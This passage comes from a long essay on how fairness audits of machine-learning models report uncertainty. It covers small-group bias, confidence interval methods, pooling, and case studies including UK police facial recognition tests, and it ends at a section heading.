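A summary can also hide a serious problem in one group. If a model is correct for 80% of people in 99 groups and for 30% in the last one, the true variance is 0.0025, a standard deviation of five points. A set of 100 groups that all differ slightly could have the same variance. The failing group would be obvious in a per-group table, since 15 correct predictions out of 50 give a Wilson interval of 0.19 to 0.44. A developer could use the corrected variance to shortlist models and then check those models with the table. Lum and colleagues also call the detailed breakdown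 useful, and warn that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee a fair system.

### Measuring whether an update reduced a gap

The bias in absolute gaps can also distort comparisons between two versions of a model, because the two biases may not cancel. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the old model has a rate of 50% in both groups and the updated model has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the true gap grows by five points. With 500 people in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, the old model's gap is overestimated by 1.99 points on average and the new model's by only 0.04, because a real gap of five points rarely changes sign by chance. The auditor therefore finds an average increase of 3.05 points instead of five. With 25 and 100 people, the average increase is only 0.86 points.

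Repeating the audit over ten periods makes the estimates vary only about a third as much, but they still centre on 3.05. In a simulation of this case, nominal 95% intervals contained the true increase in 12% of 2,000 audits. Yet 58% of the audits correctly concluded that the gap had grown by more than half a point, and none reached a wrong conclusion. Coverage alone doesn't determine how often an audit misleads people, because an interval from 2 to 4 points excludes the true value of 5 but still supports the correct conclusion.

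The reverse can also happen, as in the earlier comparison of two bootstrap methods. The percentile method, which Petersen and colleagues use, takes the middle 95% of the resampled values. The basic method flips that range around the observed estimate. Suppose an auditor estimates that an update changed the gap by −2 points, with a percentile interval of −3.2 to 0.2. The basic interval is then −4.2 to −0.8. The two intervals are equally wide, but with a margin of half a point, only the basic interval supports the claim that the gap shrank.

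In Ceross and Zhu's comparison, basic intervals gave about five times as many firm conclusions as percentile intervals, but 10.3% of those conclusions were wrong, compared with 3.7% for percentile intervals. A developer who wants a clear result could get one more often by choosing the basic method, but it would also be wrong more often.

Neither method is always better. In the example where the old model had no gap, basic intervals raised coverage from 12% to 69%. Ceross and Zhu also tried a much more cautious method. In three settings they report in detail, its intervals always contained the true change but never supported a firm conclusion.

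The group rates that Ceross and Zhu want auditors to report don't have the bias of absolute gaps. In the example, the rates would average 50% for both groups under one version, and 50% and 55% under the other. Group rates also show whether a smaller gap is an improvement. When Ceross and Zhu compared models on US employment data, regular updates reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when all records were weighted equally. But the false positive rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher than without updates.

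The group rates are therefore more reliable here than the change in the absolute gap. An auditor can also report each version's signed gap with an interval, which avoids the bias and still lets readers make the comparison.

### Calibration errors that depend on group size

Some per-group values are biased, however, mainly calibration error. Petersen and colleagues used a simulation to show how this bias depends on group size. They drew risk scores evenly between 0 and 1 and drew outcomes so that the scores were either perfectly calibrated or clearly miscalibrated. They computed several common measures of calibration error at different sample sizes, with 100 repetitions each. The standard measures, with 15 bins, were much too high in small samples, especially when the model was well calibrated.

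By a rough calculation, the usual calibration error for a perfectly calibrated model with 15 equally full bins averages about 0.10 for a group of 150 people and 0.01 for a group of 15,000. The correct value is zero for both. Reporting each group's error with its own interval would therefore make the model look far worse for the smaller group, and the intervals probably wouldn't overlap.

Petersen and colleagues propose a corrected metric that subtracts an estimate of the noise and adjusts the number of bins, with at least ten people in each. It had the least bias of the metrics they tested. But they put percentile bootstrap intervals around it, which Lum and colleagues' result suggests is risky. Resampling adds a second round of noise and the metric subtracts only one, so the intervals may still be too high in small groups. The simulation didn't test this, because it measured the bias of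 the metric and not the coverage of the intervals.

AUROC and simple rates don't have this bias, but Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that they can still be impossible to compute. The true positive rate, for example, requires at least one person with the outcome. If the base rate is 10%, a random group of ten people has a 35% chance of containing nobody with the outcome. An auditor should then report the rate as undefined, because a 0 would suggest that the model missed everyone with the outcome, and leaving out the row would hide the group.

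### Intervals for very small groups

Even for an unbiased rate, some common intervals are badly wrong in small groups, mostly when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model is correct for 95% of people in a group and the auditor tests it on ten of them:

| Correct predictions | Chance of this result | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 60% | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
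| 9 of 10 | 32% | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 8 of 10 | 7% | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

The most likely result is a perfect score, in which case the Wald interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true rate. Its coverage is therefore only 40%. The percentile bootstrap has the same problem. The Wilson interval is far more useful, with 91% coverage, although this is still below 95%.

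*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases with true rates from 0.5 to 0.95. For high rates and fewer than 50 cases, Wald intervals often covered the true rate less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The percentile bootstrap also did poorly at high rates. Wilson intervals and two similar methods came much closer to 95% coverage. Two guides to evaluating language models, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), also found that Wilson intervals work well for yes-or-no results in small samples.

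For metrics without a confidence interval formula, Anglin proposes adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling, so that a perfect score no longer produces an interval of zero width. In the simulations of simple rates, this adjustment kept coverage at about 95% or higher. It also worked for the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. With 30 to 100 cases, a tenth of which had the outcome, ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage.

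Resampling whole templates, which Wang recommends for repeated prompts, may still give intervals that are too narrow when there are few templates. Anglin simulated a similar case, in which 20 people each wrote about 30 texts. Resampling people and keeping all of each person's texts together gave 92% coverage, even with the imaginary cases added. Resampling people and then texts within each person gave 95%.

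A correct interval can still be too wide to be useful. Anglin calculates that if the true rate is 0.80, an auditor needs about 245 cases for a 95% interval that extends no more than five points to either side. If this is a true positive rate and the group's base rate is 10%, the auditor needs about 2,450 people from the group. Many audits include far fewer people from a minority group, so their per-group intervals will often be uninformative.

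### Bayesian estimates

Ferrara also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small groups and uses Bayesian methods instead, as in the size-adaptive test described earlier. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) apply such a method to all of a model's results at once. They count the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each group, and add one to each count as a neutral starting assumption. They then draw many sets of underlying rates that are plausible given these counts.

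From each simulated set of rates, an auditor can compute any metric for every group and any gap between groups. The draws therefore give a range for each group and each gap, so the auditor can report both. Barrainkua and colleagues also draw new counts from each set of rates. This adds sampling noise, so their ranges describe what another test of the same size might find and are wider than an auditor needs for the true rates.

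Barrainkua and colleagues acknowledge that the starting assumption matters more in small groups. They found that other common neutral assumptions gave similar results overall. However, adding one to each count pulls every rate towards 50%. If the true positive rate is 0.95 in two groups, with 20 people who have the outcome in one and 2,000 in the other, the estimates will average 0.91 and 0.95, a gap of four points even though the true rates are equal.

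### Pooling data across groups

Another option is to use data from larger groups to improve the estimates for smaller ones. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used hospital records of diabetes patients. A test set of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80 but only 6 were both Hispanic and over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups formed from sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

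Their method estimates the metric for those six women partly from other women, other patients over 80 and other Hispanic patients. It fits a regression with a term for each attribute and an extra term for each specific group. A penalty keeps the extra terms small unless the data clearly support larger ones. To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the full population and drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from it. The pooled estimates were much closer to the true values than estimates made separately for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer.

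Pooling improved the intervals less than the estimates. The pooled intervals were up to 20% narrower than intervals from separate estimates, and both kinds had about the right coverage on average across groups. The separate intervals achieved this coverage because Herlihy and colleagues used data from all groups to estimate how much individual results vary. An older Bayesian method gave the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true value far too often.

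In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) also pool data between organisations that use the same model. They trained a model on census data from California and evaluated it in 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, sharing group averages roughly halved the typical error compared with evaluating each place and group separately, but made the estimates worse in two of the 50 places.

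But pooling also pulls groups towards each other, which makes a model look fairer than it is. Briscoe and colleagues' version shows this most clearly, because it adds a fixed number of imaginary people, often ten, to a small group and gives them results that match everyone else's. The hospital selected 12 of 40 patients in group A (30%) and 40% of group B. Adding ten imaginary patients to group A, four of them selected, raises its rate to (12 + 4)/50, or 32%, and shrinks the gap from ten points to eight. In a group of only ten people, the same addition would halve any gap from the rest, whether or not the gap was real.

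Briscoe and colleagues found that pooling reduced the average error for all 15 metrics they tested. But pooling works less well the more a small group differs from the others, and an audit is partly meant to find such groups. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions, so they consider it extremely important to examine confidence intervals too. An auditor who pools should also print the raw counts, so that readers can see how much of a small group's result came from people outside it.

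## Audits of real data

Audits of real data can show how much readers learn from a report and what they would have missed if the auditor had given them only a verdict. Unlike simulations, these audits can't show whether a way of reporting leads to correct conclusions.

### Recidivism and depression risk

Petersen and colleagues tried their format in two case studies. In the first, they predicted which young people in Catalonia would reoffend within five years of finishing an educational programme that followed a conviction. They had 4,652 records, with a recidivism rate of 34%. They kept a fifth of the records, about 930, for testing, and each of the 41 groups had at least 100 test cases.

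The model was reasonable overall, with an AUROC above 0.7, but the intervals for small groups were so wide that Petersen and colleagues called reliable statements about its fairness "near-impossible". In a group of 100 with the average recidivism rate, 34 people reoffended. By a rough calculation, if the AUROC for that group is 0.70, its 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.81, so the model could be only a little better than guessing or quite good. The interval for the gap in AUROC between two separate groups of this size would extend about 0.16 on each side of the estimate. Reporting only "no significant difference" between them would hide that uncertainty.

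The groups also overlap a lot. There are 41 groups of at least 100 people, drawn from only 930 people, so each person belongs to at least four groups on average. Readers therefore can't calculate most of the confidence intervals for gaps between groups from the groups' separate intervals.

The second case study used a national registry to predict who would receive a diagnosis of major depression. Petersen and colleagues built two cohorts of about 240,000 people each, and half the people in each cohort had a diagnosis. They trained the model on one cohort and tested it on two thirds of the other, about 160,000 people. They formed groups by combining up to three attributes, such as age, income and heritage, and analysed the 886 groups that had at least 2,000 test subjects.

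AUROC ranged from 0.6 to 0.75 across the 886 groups. For a group of 2,000 people, half of them with a diagnosis, the confidence interval extends only about 0.02 on each side of the estimate. If all the groups were this small and had the same true AUROC, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by only about 0.07 by chance. The observed gap is 0.15, so readers can tell without an interval for the gap that the model ranks people in some groups much better than in others.

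The detailed graphs also showed that people in groups with a low AUROC tended to get less extreme scores. A health service that offered help to the highest scorers first would therefore reach these groups later, which a test of equal AUROC would not detect.

The calibration results are less certain. Petersen and colleagues found that calibration was clearly better for some groups than for others, and that the groups with poor calibration tended to be small. Their corrected metric reduces the bias in small groups but doesn't remove it, so group size may explain part of this pattern.

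They also show results for only eight of the 886 groups, so the expert sees less than 1% of the rows their format calls for.

### A group of 42 students

An expert can sometimes reach an answer even when groups are small. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early warning systems, which colleges use to predict which new students are unlikely to complete their programme. Colleges usually buy these systems and can't change the model, so the researchers tested six methods that only adjust its output. They trained a stand-in for the commercial model on records from a college in Ontario and tested it on 42,138 students.

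A positive prediction here is that the student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student who would get no help.

The test data included 42 students of "unknown gender", a category that combines non-binary students, students who preferred not to answer and students with missing data. The results table gives their rates to three decimals without intervals. The rates imply the counts below, which are enough to calculate Wilson intervals:

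| | Women | Men | Unknown gender | 95% interval for unknown gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.966 | 0.931 | 0.667 (12 of 18) | 0.44 to 0.84 |
| False positive rate | 0.561 | 0.406 | 0.292 (7 of 24) | 0.15 to 0.49 |
| Expected to succeed | 0.878 | 0.770 | 0.452 (19 of 42) | 0.31 to 0.60 |

There were roughly 21,000 women and 21,000 men, so their intervals extend less than two points on each side. Even the top of the small group's interval for the true positive rate, 0.84, is well below the rate for men. The model therefore wrongly flags successful students more often in this group than among men, although the size of the gap is uncertain. The small group's false positive rate is lower than the rate for women but could be the same as the rate for men.

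The intervals matter even more for judging the fairness methods. One method, which relabels uncertain predictions, raised the group's true positive rate from 0.667 to 0.722, a difference of one student. McConvey and colleagues highlight an increase of more than 0.03 as an improvement, but with 18 successful students the smallest possible increase is 0.056, so any increase qualifies. The same method raised the false positive rate from 0.292 to 0.417, which means three more struggling students whom no adviser would contact. McConvey and colleagues do warn readers to be cautious about groups of fewer than 100, but readers could better judge how cautious to be if the paper printed the counts.

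A summary of the gap can also leave out the small group. McConvey and colleagues report that calibrating the model's scores narrowed the gender gap in true positive rates from 5.5 to 3.5 percentage points, but this compares only women and men. When the small group is included, the largest gap grew from 26 to 30 points, because the rate for women rose while the small group's rate stayed at 12 of 18. The interval for the 30-point gap is about 13 to 53 points.

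### Pass-fail limits on a gap

An auditor who compares a gap with a single limit can reach a different verdict even when the people and the training stay the same. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the trained model, records, decision threshold and audit code fixed, and changed only how the computer calculated the scores. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and companies often choose coarser rounding to run large models faster. A model passed if its largest gap between groups was at most 0.05.

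They first analysed a logistic regression, a small neural network and a language model with 4 billion parameters, using public data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. Slightly different arithmetic changed a few decisions but no verdicts in the planned tests. Coarser formats, some of which also round the model's stored weights, changed more decisions and some verdicts:

| | 95% interval for the gap contained 0.05 | Interval did not contain 0.05 |
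|---|---|---|
| First models | 6 of 17 verdicts changed | 0 of 43 changed |
| Larger language model, tested later | 2 of 5 changed | 0 of 15 changed |

Both changes in the second row came from one audit, in which the larger model predicted whether 20,000 people had a job. The share it predicted to be employed differed between men and women by 5.67 percentage points, which was over the five-point limit, so it failed. In an 8-bit format, the model had a gap of 4.17 points and passed. But the confidence interval for the original gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the data were not enough to establish that the original model was over the limit.

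The pass also hid a large change in the predictions. The 8-bit version predicted that 54% of people were employed, compared with 45% before. When Zhang and Chu made it select as many people as the original, the gap was 5.41 points and it failed again. Comparing the selection rates for men and women before and after would have shown that both rose.

In another analysis, which weighted people to represent the whole population, a small change in the arithmetic moved a gap from 0.04999 to 0.0501. This changed the model's result from pass to fail, although no expert would consider those gaps different.

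The split between 17 and 43 verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and Chu made it after seeing the results for the first models, although they fixed the rule in advance for the larger model. The 17 verdicts closest to the 0.05 limit also include all six changes, so the intervals predicted changes no better than distance from the limit did. At a different decision threshold, one verdict changed even though its interval, 0.065 to 0.081, excluded 0.05. This can happen because a confidence interval describes variation between samples of people, not between ways of computing a score. Equivalence tests can be fragile too. Under one format, a finding of equivalence no longer held, even though the original interval was inside the margin.

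In the employment audit, separate intervals for men and women would each extend about one point. A reader could tell that the groups differed, but would need an interval for the gap to see that it was unclear whether the gap exceeded the five-point limit. In the mortgage audits, by contrast, readers need the values for each group to see which groups differed most. All three verdicts that changed there depended on a "joint" category for applications whose two applicants differed in sex or ethnicity. In the audit by sex, the largest gap was between joint applications and those from women, while the comparison of men with women passed in both formats.

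### Seven false matches

British police forces have relied on findings of "no significant difference" to defend their use of facial recognition. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that police in London and South Wales use to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that about 400 actors and police cadets walked past cameras about 4,000 times. The software compared their faces with 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any similarity score above a threshold was a false match.

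Mansfield counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. By this rule, false matches were equitable across gender, ethnicity and age at the default threshold of 0.60. The section on false matches gives no p-value for that threshold, but it does give the number of people affected:

| | People tested | People with a false match | 95% Wilson interval |
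|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98 | 4 | 1.6% to 10.0% |
| Black | 111 | 3 | 0.9% to 7.6% |
| White | 170 | 0 | 0% to 2.2% |

These intervals are far too wide to establish equality. Professor Pete Fussey objected in August 2025 that London's Metropolitan Police were drawing decisive conclusions from "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

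The counts cast doubt on the claim that the differences weren't significant. If the seven people had been selected at random from these three groups, the chance that none would be White would be about 1.5%. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, an age group that made up about a quarter of the walks. The chance of that would be below one in 10,000. Exact tests that don't single out a group in advance give p-values of about 0.02 for ethnicity and below 0.001 for age. After a correction for testing three attributes, the ethnicity result would be borderline, but the age result would still be clearly significant.

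At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White people, and Mansfield calls that imbalance significant. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a page on a police website, summarises the study by saying there are settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". That sentence omits the fact that the finding at the default setting came from seven people.

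The Metropolitan Police later moved to a threshold of 0.64, at which the test had produced no false matches. According to The Guardian, Fussey replied that the test therefore hadn't assessed false matches at the setting the police call free of bias. With no errors in any group, the confidence intervals run from 0 to 3.8% for Asian people, 3.3% for Black people and 2.2% for White people. These results are consistent with equal rates, but also with a much higher rate in one group.

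A better argument for the police is that false matches are rare. For a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield expects fewer than one false match per 25,000 passers-by at that threshold. This limits how many people a difference between groups could affect, and the police need not claim that the groups are equal.

### Error rates by group in a police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) comes much closer to the 2023 format. It tests different software, which police use to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database for an unknown suspect. NPL used largely the same volunteers and searched for people who weren't in the test database, so any match above the threshold was false. It printed a rate and a standard error for each group at a threshold of 0.80, which give these approximate intervals:

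| | False positive rate at 0.80 | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Rate at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.04 | 0% to 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 1.1 | 1.8% to 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Black | 5.5% | 1.5 | 2.6% to 8.4% | 0.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0% to 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.6 | 4.8% to 15.0% | 1.2% |

The rates show that the problem among Black people almost entirely affects Black women, which a single result for ethnicity would not reveal. Because Black men and Black women are separate groups, readers can also calculate the gap between them, which is 9.5 points with an interval of roughly 4 to 15.

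NPL considers the differences at 0.85 too small to assess as significant, although their direction is similar. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found only 87% of the Black people in the database, compared with 91% of the White people and 98% of the Asian people. Raising the threshold therefore trades a disparity in false positives for one in correct identifications.

The metric matters as well. With no threshold, the software ranked the correct photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so it looked almost perfect for every group. In 2023, Mansfield had rated the other software's database searches equitable based only on this kind of evidence.

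The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* responds that the government has bought a new algorithm, which police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". Readers would need the new algorithm's error rates by group, and the number of errors behind them, to judge this claim. The deputy head of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained about a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects.

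### Two tests of the same cameras

Verdicts can also make studies seem to disagree when their results are similar. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another system for scanning crowds. At a threshold of 55 on that system's scale, it correctly recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men on the watchlist, the highest and lowest rates of any group, but the differences were not significant. Only three people had a false match. NPL says this is too few for the variation to be significant, yet NPL rates the system equitable at this threshold.

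Essex Police commissioned the University of Cambridge to run a separate study of the same technology, in which 188 actors walked past police cameras. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black participants than other participants. The system also recognised Black people more often in the other study, but the difference there was not significant.

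The Cambridge study also found that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although a quarter of the participants were, and reported that this was unlikely to be chance alone. If errors were random, four or more of six would be Black about 4% of the time. The result is suggestive, but it rests on as little data as NPL's seven false matches. Essex Police paused the cameras, revised its procedures and later said it was confident it could start using them again.

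## How people read intervals, and who judges the gap

Petersen and colleagues' third premise is that a domain expert should decide how large and how certain a gap has to be before it counts as a problem. This assumes that experts can judge a gap from separate intervals for each group. Researchers have tested how well scientists, students and online workers read intervals, but almost never with fairness reports. Whether the expert should have the final say is a question about values and about who bears the consequences of mistakes.

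### Trained readers and error bars

In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia and colleagues invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to complete a task online. The 473 who took part adjusted a figure showing two averages with error bars until they thought the averages were just significantly different at the 5% level. The right answer depends on what the bars show. For independent groups of similar size, 95% intervals should overlap somewhat, while one-standard-error bars should have a gap between them. Belia and colleagues concluded that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions and did not properly distinguish the two kinds of bar.

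An expert reading a fairness audit has a harder task than these researchers did, and usually has less statistical training. The expert must combine two intervals of different widths and compare the result with a nonzero decision margin.

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) asked psychology students and researchers in the Netherlands to mark six statements about a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average as true or false. All six were false under the strict definition of a confidence interval. Researchers marked 3.45 of them as true on average, and first-year students who had never studied statistical inference marked 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers marked all six as false, and researchers who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better.

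Someone guessing at random would accept three statements, so this result looks very bad, but it depends on a very strict reading. One of the statements counted as false is that we can be 95% confident that the true average lies in the interval, which is how many textbooks put it. In *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) argue that the study's design may have produced the result, since accepting some of the statements doesn't prove a misunderstanding. They ran a new version with two correct statements added. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) respond to a similar criticism by saying that nothing in the data suggests that people had the more charitable readings in mind.

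Most of this dispute matters little for an audit. An expert who thinks there is a 95% probability that group A's true selection rate is between 0.18 and 0.45 will usually make the same decision as one who knows the strict definition. It is more worrying that 86% of the researchers agreed that the hypothesis of a zero average was likely to be wrong, the statement they accepted most often. Accepting it means treating the interval as a significance test, a habit Petersen and colleagues want to avoid.

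People seem to interpret intervals somewhat better than p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, all students, researchers or professionals. Presenting estimates with intervals instead of p-values reduced some errors, but error rates stayed high. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which students who saw an interval instead of a test result were less likely to conclude that there was no effect, though about 30% still did when the interval included zero.

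This evidence supports replacing verdicts with intervals, but it doesn't support reporting only an interval for each group, because an interval for the gap would replace the verdict just as well. In their seven rules for reading error bars, published in 2005, Cumming and Sue Finch advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest, which in a fairness comparison is the gap.

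### Averages and individuals

A confidence interval shows how precisely the auditor has measured an average. Many readers confuse this with how much individuals differ, but with enough data the interval becomes very narrow even if individuals vary a lot.

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested this with a game in which the player who slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. But individual slides have a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, and others saw prediction intervals, which show where 95% of individual slides would land.

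The analysis covered 1,743 people. When the caption matched the graph, people who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while those who saw prediction intervals said 67%. The confidence interval group was willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder, compared with 50 in the prediction interval group. A player trying only to maximise expected winnings would pay 17.50. Adding the missing information to the caption narrowed the difference between the groups but didn't remove it.

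In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues also tested a much better boulder, which wins 76% of the time. People who saw prediction intervals raised their estimate by about ten percentage points, but people who saw confidence intervals raised theirs by only three, partly because many had already answered close to 100% for the weaker boulder. Part of the problem was the graph's axis, which covered only a few metres because the confidence intervals were so narrow, so a four-metre difference looked huge. Plotting the confidence intervals on the wider axis lowered what people would pay for the weaker boulder from 88 to 70 Ice Dollars, still well above the 52 offered by people who saw prediction intervals.

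A large fairness audit could mislead readers in the same way. Suppose a model selects 30% of one group and 40% of another, with 10,000 people in each. The intervals would be narrow and far apart. But if someone picks one person at random from each group, the model will treat the two the same 54% of the time. It will select only the person from the second group 28% of the time, and only the person from the first group 18% of the time. Readers can work this out from the two rates, so they may be less likely to be misled than readers who see an average distance. They can't do this for metrics such as average estimated salary, because the interval doesn't show how much salaries vary.

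The way readers picture a group can also affect whom they blame for a gap. In *Dispersion vs Disparity*, Holder and Xiong (2022) showed US online workers charts of outcomes such as wages or life expectancy in several groups. Participants rated explanations for the differences from 0 to 100, though the charts didn't support any of them. Some explanations were personal, for example that people in group A work harder, and others were external, for example that they work in more expensive restaurants.

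In the first experiment, with 329 participants, people who saw bar charts of group averages rated their agreement with personal explanations about 7 points higher than people who saw a dot for every individual. In the second, with 434 participants, the difference was again about 7 points, this time between people who saw plain averages and people who saw prediction intervals. Both effects are small, but they followed a single look at a chart.

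The evidence on confidence intervals is weaker. In the third experiment, 281 people saw either confidence or prediction intervals, and those who saw confidence intervals agreed about 5 points more with personal explanations (p = 0.04). But the type of interval did not affect personal explanations significantly more than external ones (p = 0.40). Holder and Xiong never compared confidence intervals with plain averages, so adding them to a fairness report might still improve it. A fourth experiment found no difference between charts with equal and unequal numbers of dots per group.

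If these results carry over to audits, an expert who sees that a hiring model selects fewer people from one group may decide that people in that group are less qualified, so the gap is acceptable.

### Readers of fairness reports

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people judge a gap better from one interval per group or from an interval for the gap itself. In existing studies of how people read fairness reports, participants don't see any intervals. Researchers could easily compare the two formats by simulating audits with a known gap, showing each format to different people, and asking them whether the gap exceeds a stated margin.

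The most relevant study is *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* by Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), because half the participants were domain experts. They built a dashboard for a model that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Using synthetic data with known biases, they tested the dashboard on 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers. It showed four fairness metrics and a combined score, and hid groups that were too small. Participants chose an attribute such as age or gender and named the group that the model disadvantaged most.

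Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Four named a wrong one, and most of the others gave vague answers or wrote "gender" instead of "women". People who spent longer on the task did better, but scores on a test of how well they understood the metrics didn't predict success. Verheyden and colleagues suggest that the dashboard made the worst score easy to spot, so people could point to it without knowing what it measured.

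Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they thought they understood the tool correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they already were with fairness metrics (0.51). A confident expert may therefore be no more reliable than a hesitant one. Specialists also make mistakes. Verheyden and colleagues define one metric as a group's suggestion rate divided by that of the most privileged group, so a low value suggests unfairness, but they later write that a high value indicates it.

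HR employees and job seekers did not differ significantly on any measure, but with 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also tested whether people understood the dashboard, not whether they could judge how much a gap matters, and an expert's knowledge should help most with that judgment.

*Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (2025) reports a pilot study in which people could spot differences between unlabelled groups in charts. Their answers changed with the question's wording and the chart's structure, so the paper recommends checking these impressions against statistics.

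People's judgments of a gap also depend on why they think it exists. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most with some knowledge of machine learning, to rate cancer prediction systems. In one question, a model trained only on patients of race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on patients of race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both groups: one with 88% accuracy for both, one with 83% for both, and one with 88% for race A and 78% for race B.

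When the separate models differed by ten points like this, participants on average gave the highest fairness rating to the system that kept the gap. They preferred it even to the system that was better for race B and no worse for race A, though that preference was not always statistically significant. The preference was clearest when the group with less training data had the higher accuracy. Tong and colleagues think participants in that case attributed the gap to one group's cases being harder to predict, but saw a gap in favour of the group with more data as a flaw in data collection.

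A table of intervals can't show where a gap between groups comes from. Someone who knows the setting may have that information. A hospital doctor, for example, may know that one clinic records diagnoses badly. This is a good reason to involve such a person in judging the gap, and to give them more than the table.

### One gap in two settings

The expert has to decide how large a gap matters, how sure they must be that the true gap is that large, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Experts who judge these differently can reach opposite decisions from the same data.

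Suppose a model finds 140 of 200 cases in group A, a true positive rate of 70%, and 800 of 1,000 in group B, a rate of 80%. The gap is ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 17. The cases could be cancers, with the model selecting patients for a follow-up scan, or important emails, with the model selecting which ones to put at the top of the inbox.

A cancer specialist might set a margin of five points, because a five-point gap means the model misses 50 more of every 1,000 cancers in group A. An email provider might set it at ten, because users will find most of the missed messages anyway. If neither had a strong view before seeing the data, the probability that the true gap exceeds the margin is about 92% for the cancer model and 50% for the email model.

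Whether that is enough depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the gap exceeds the margin, *M* the cost of leaving such a gap in place, and *F* the cost of fixing a model that didn't need it. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*, and fixing the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Fixing it is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

With made-up but plausible costs, the experts reach different decisions:

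| | Cancer scans | Important emails |
|---|---|---|
| Decision margin | 5 points | 10 points |
| Probability that the gap exceeds it | 92% | 50% |
| Cost of ignoring a real gap (*M*) | 9 | 1 |
| Cost of an unnecessary fix (*F*) | 1 | 3 |
| Probability needed to justify a fix | 10% | 75% |
| Decision | Fix the model | Leave it for now |

A test for a zero gap gives a p-value below 0.01 in both settings. Under the formula, an expert who won't act until the probability reaches 95% is treating an unnecessary fix as 19 times as bad as ignoring a real gap, which few people would defend for cancer scans.

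The choice of metric also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an audit procedure for clinical risk models, picks the main metric for each task on this basis. For a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, it compares groups by the share of returning patients the model misses.

This example supports Petersen and colleagues' claim that no general formula can replace knowledge of the setting, but not their format, because both experts need the interval for the gap to compare with their margins.

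### Values in the standard of evidence

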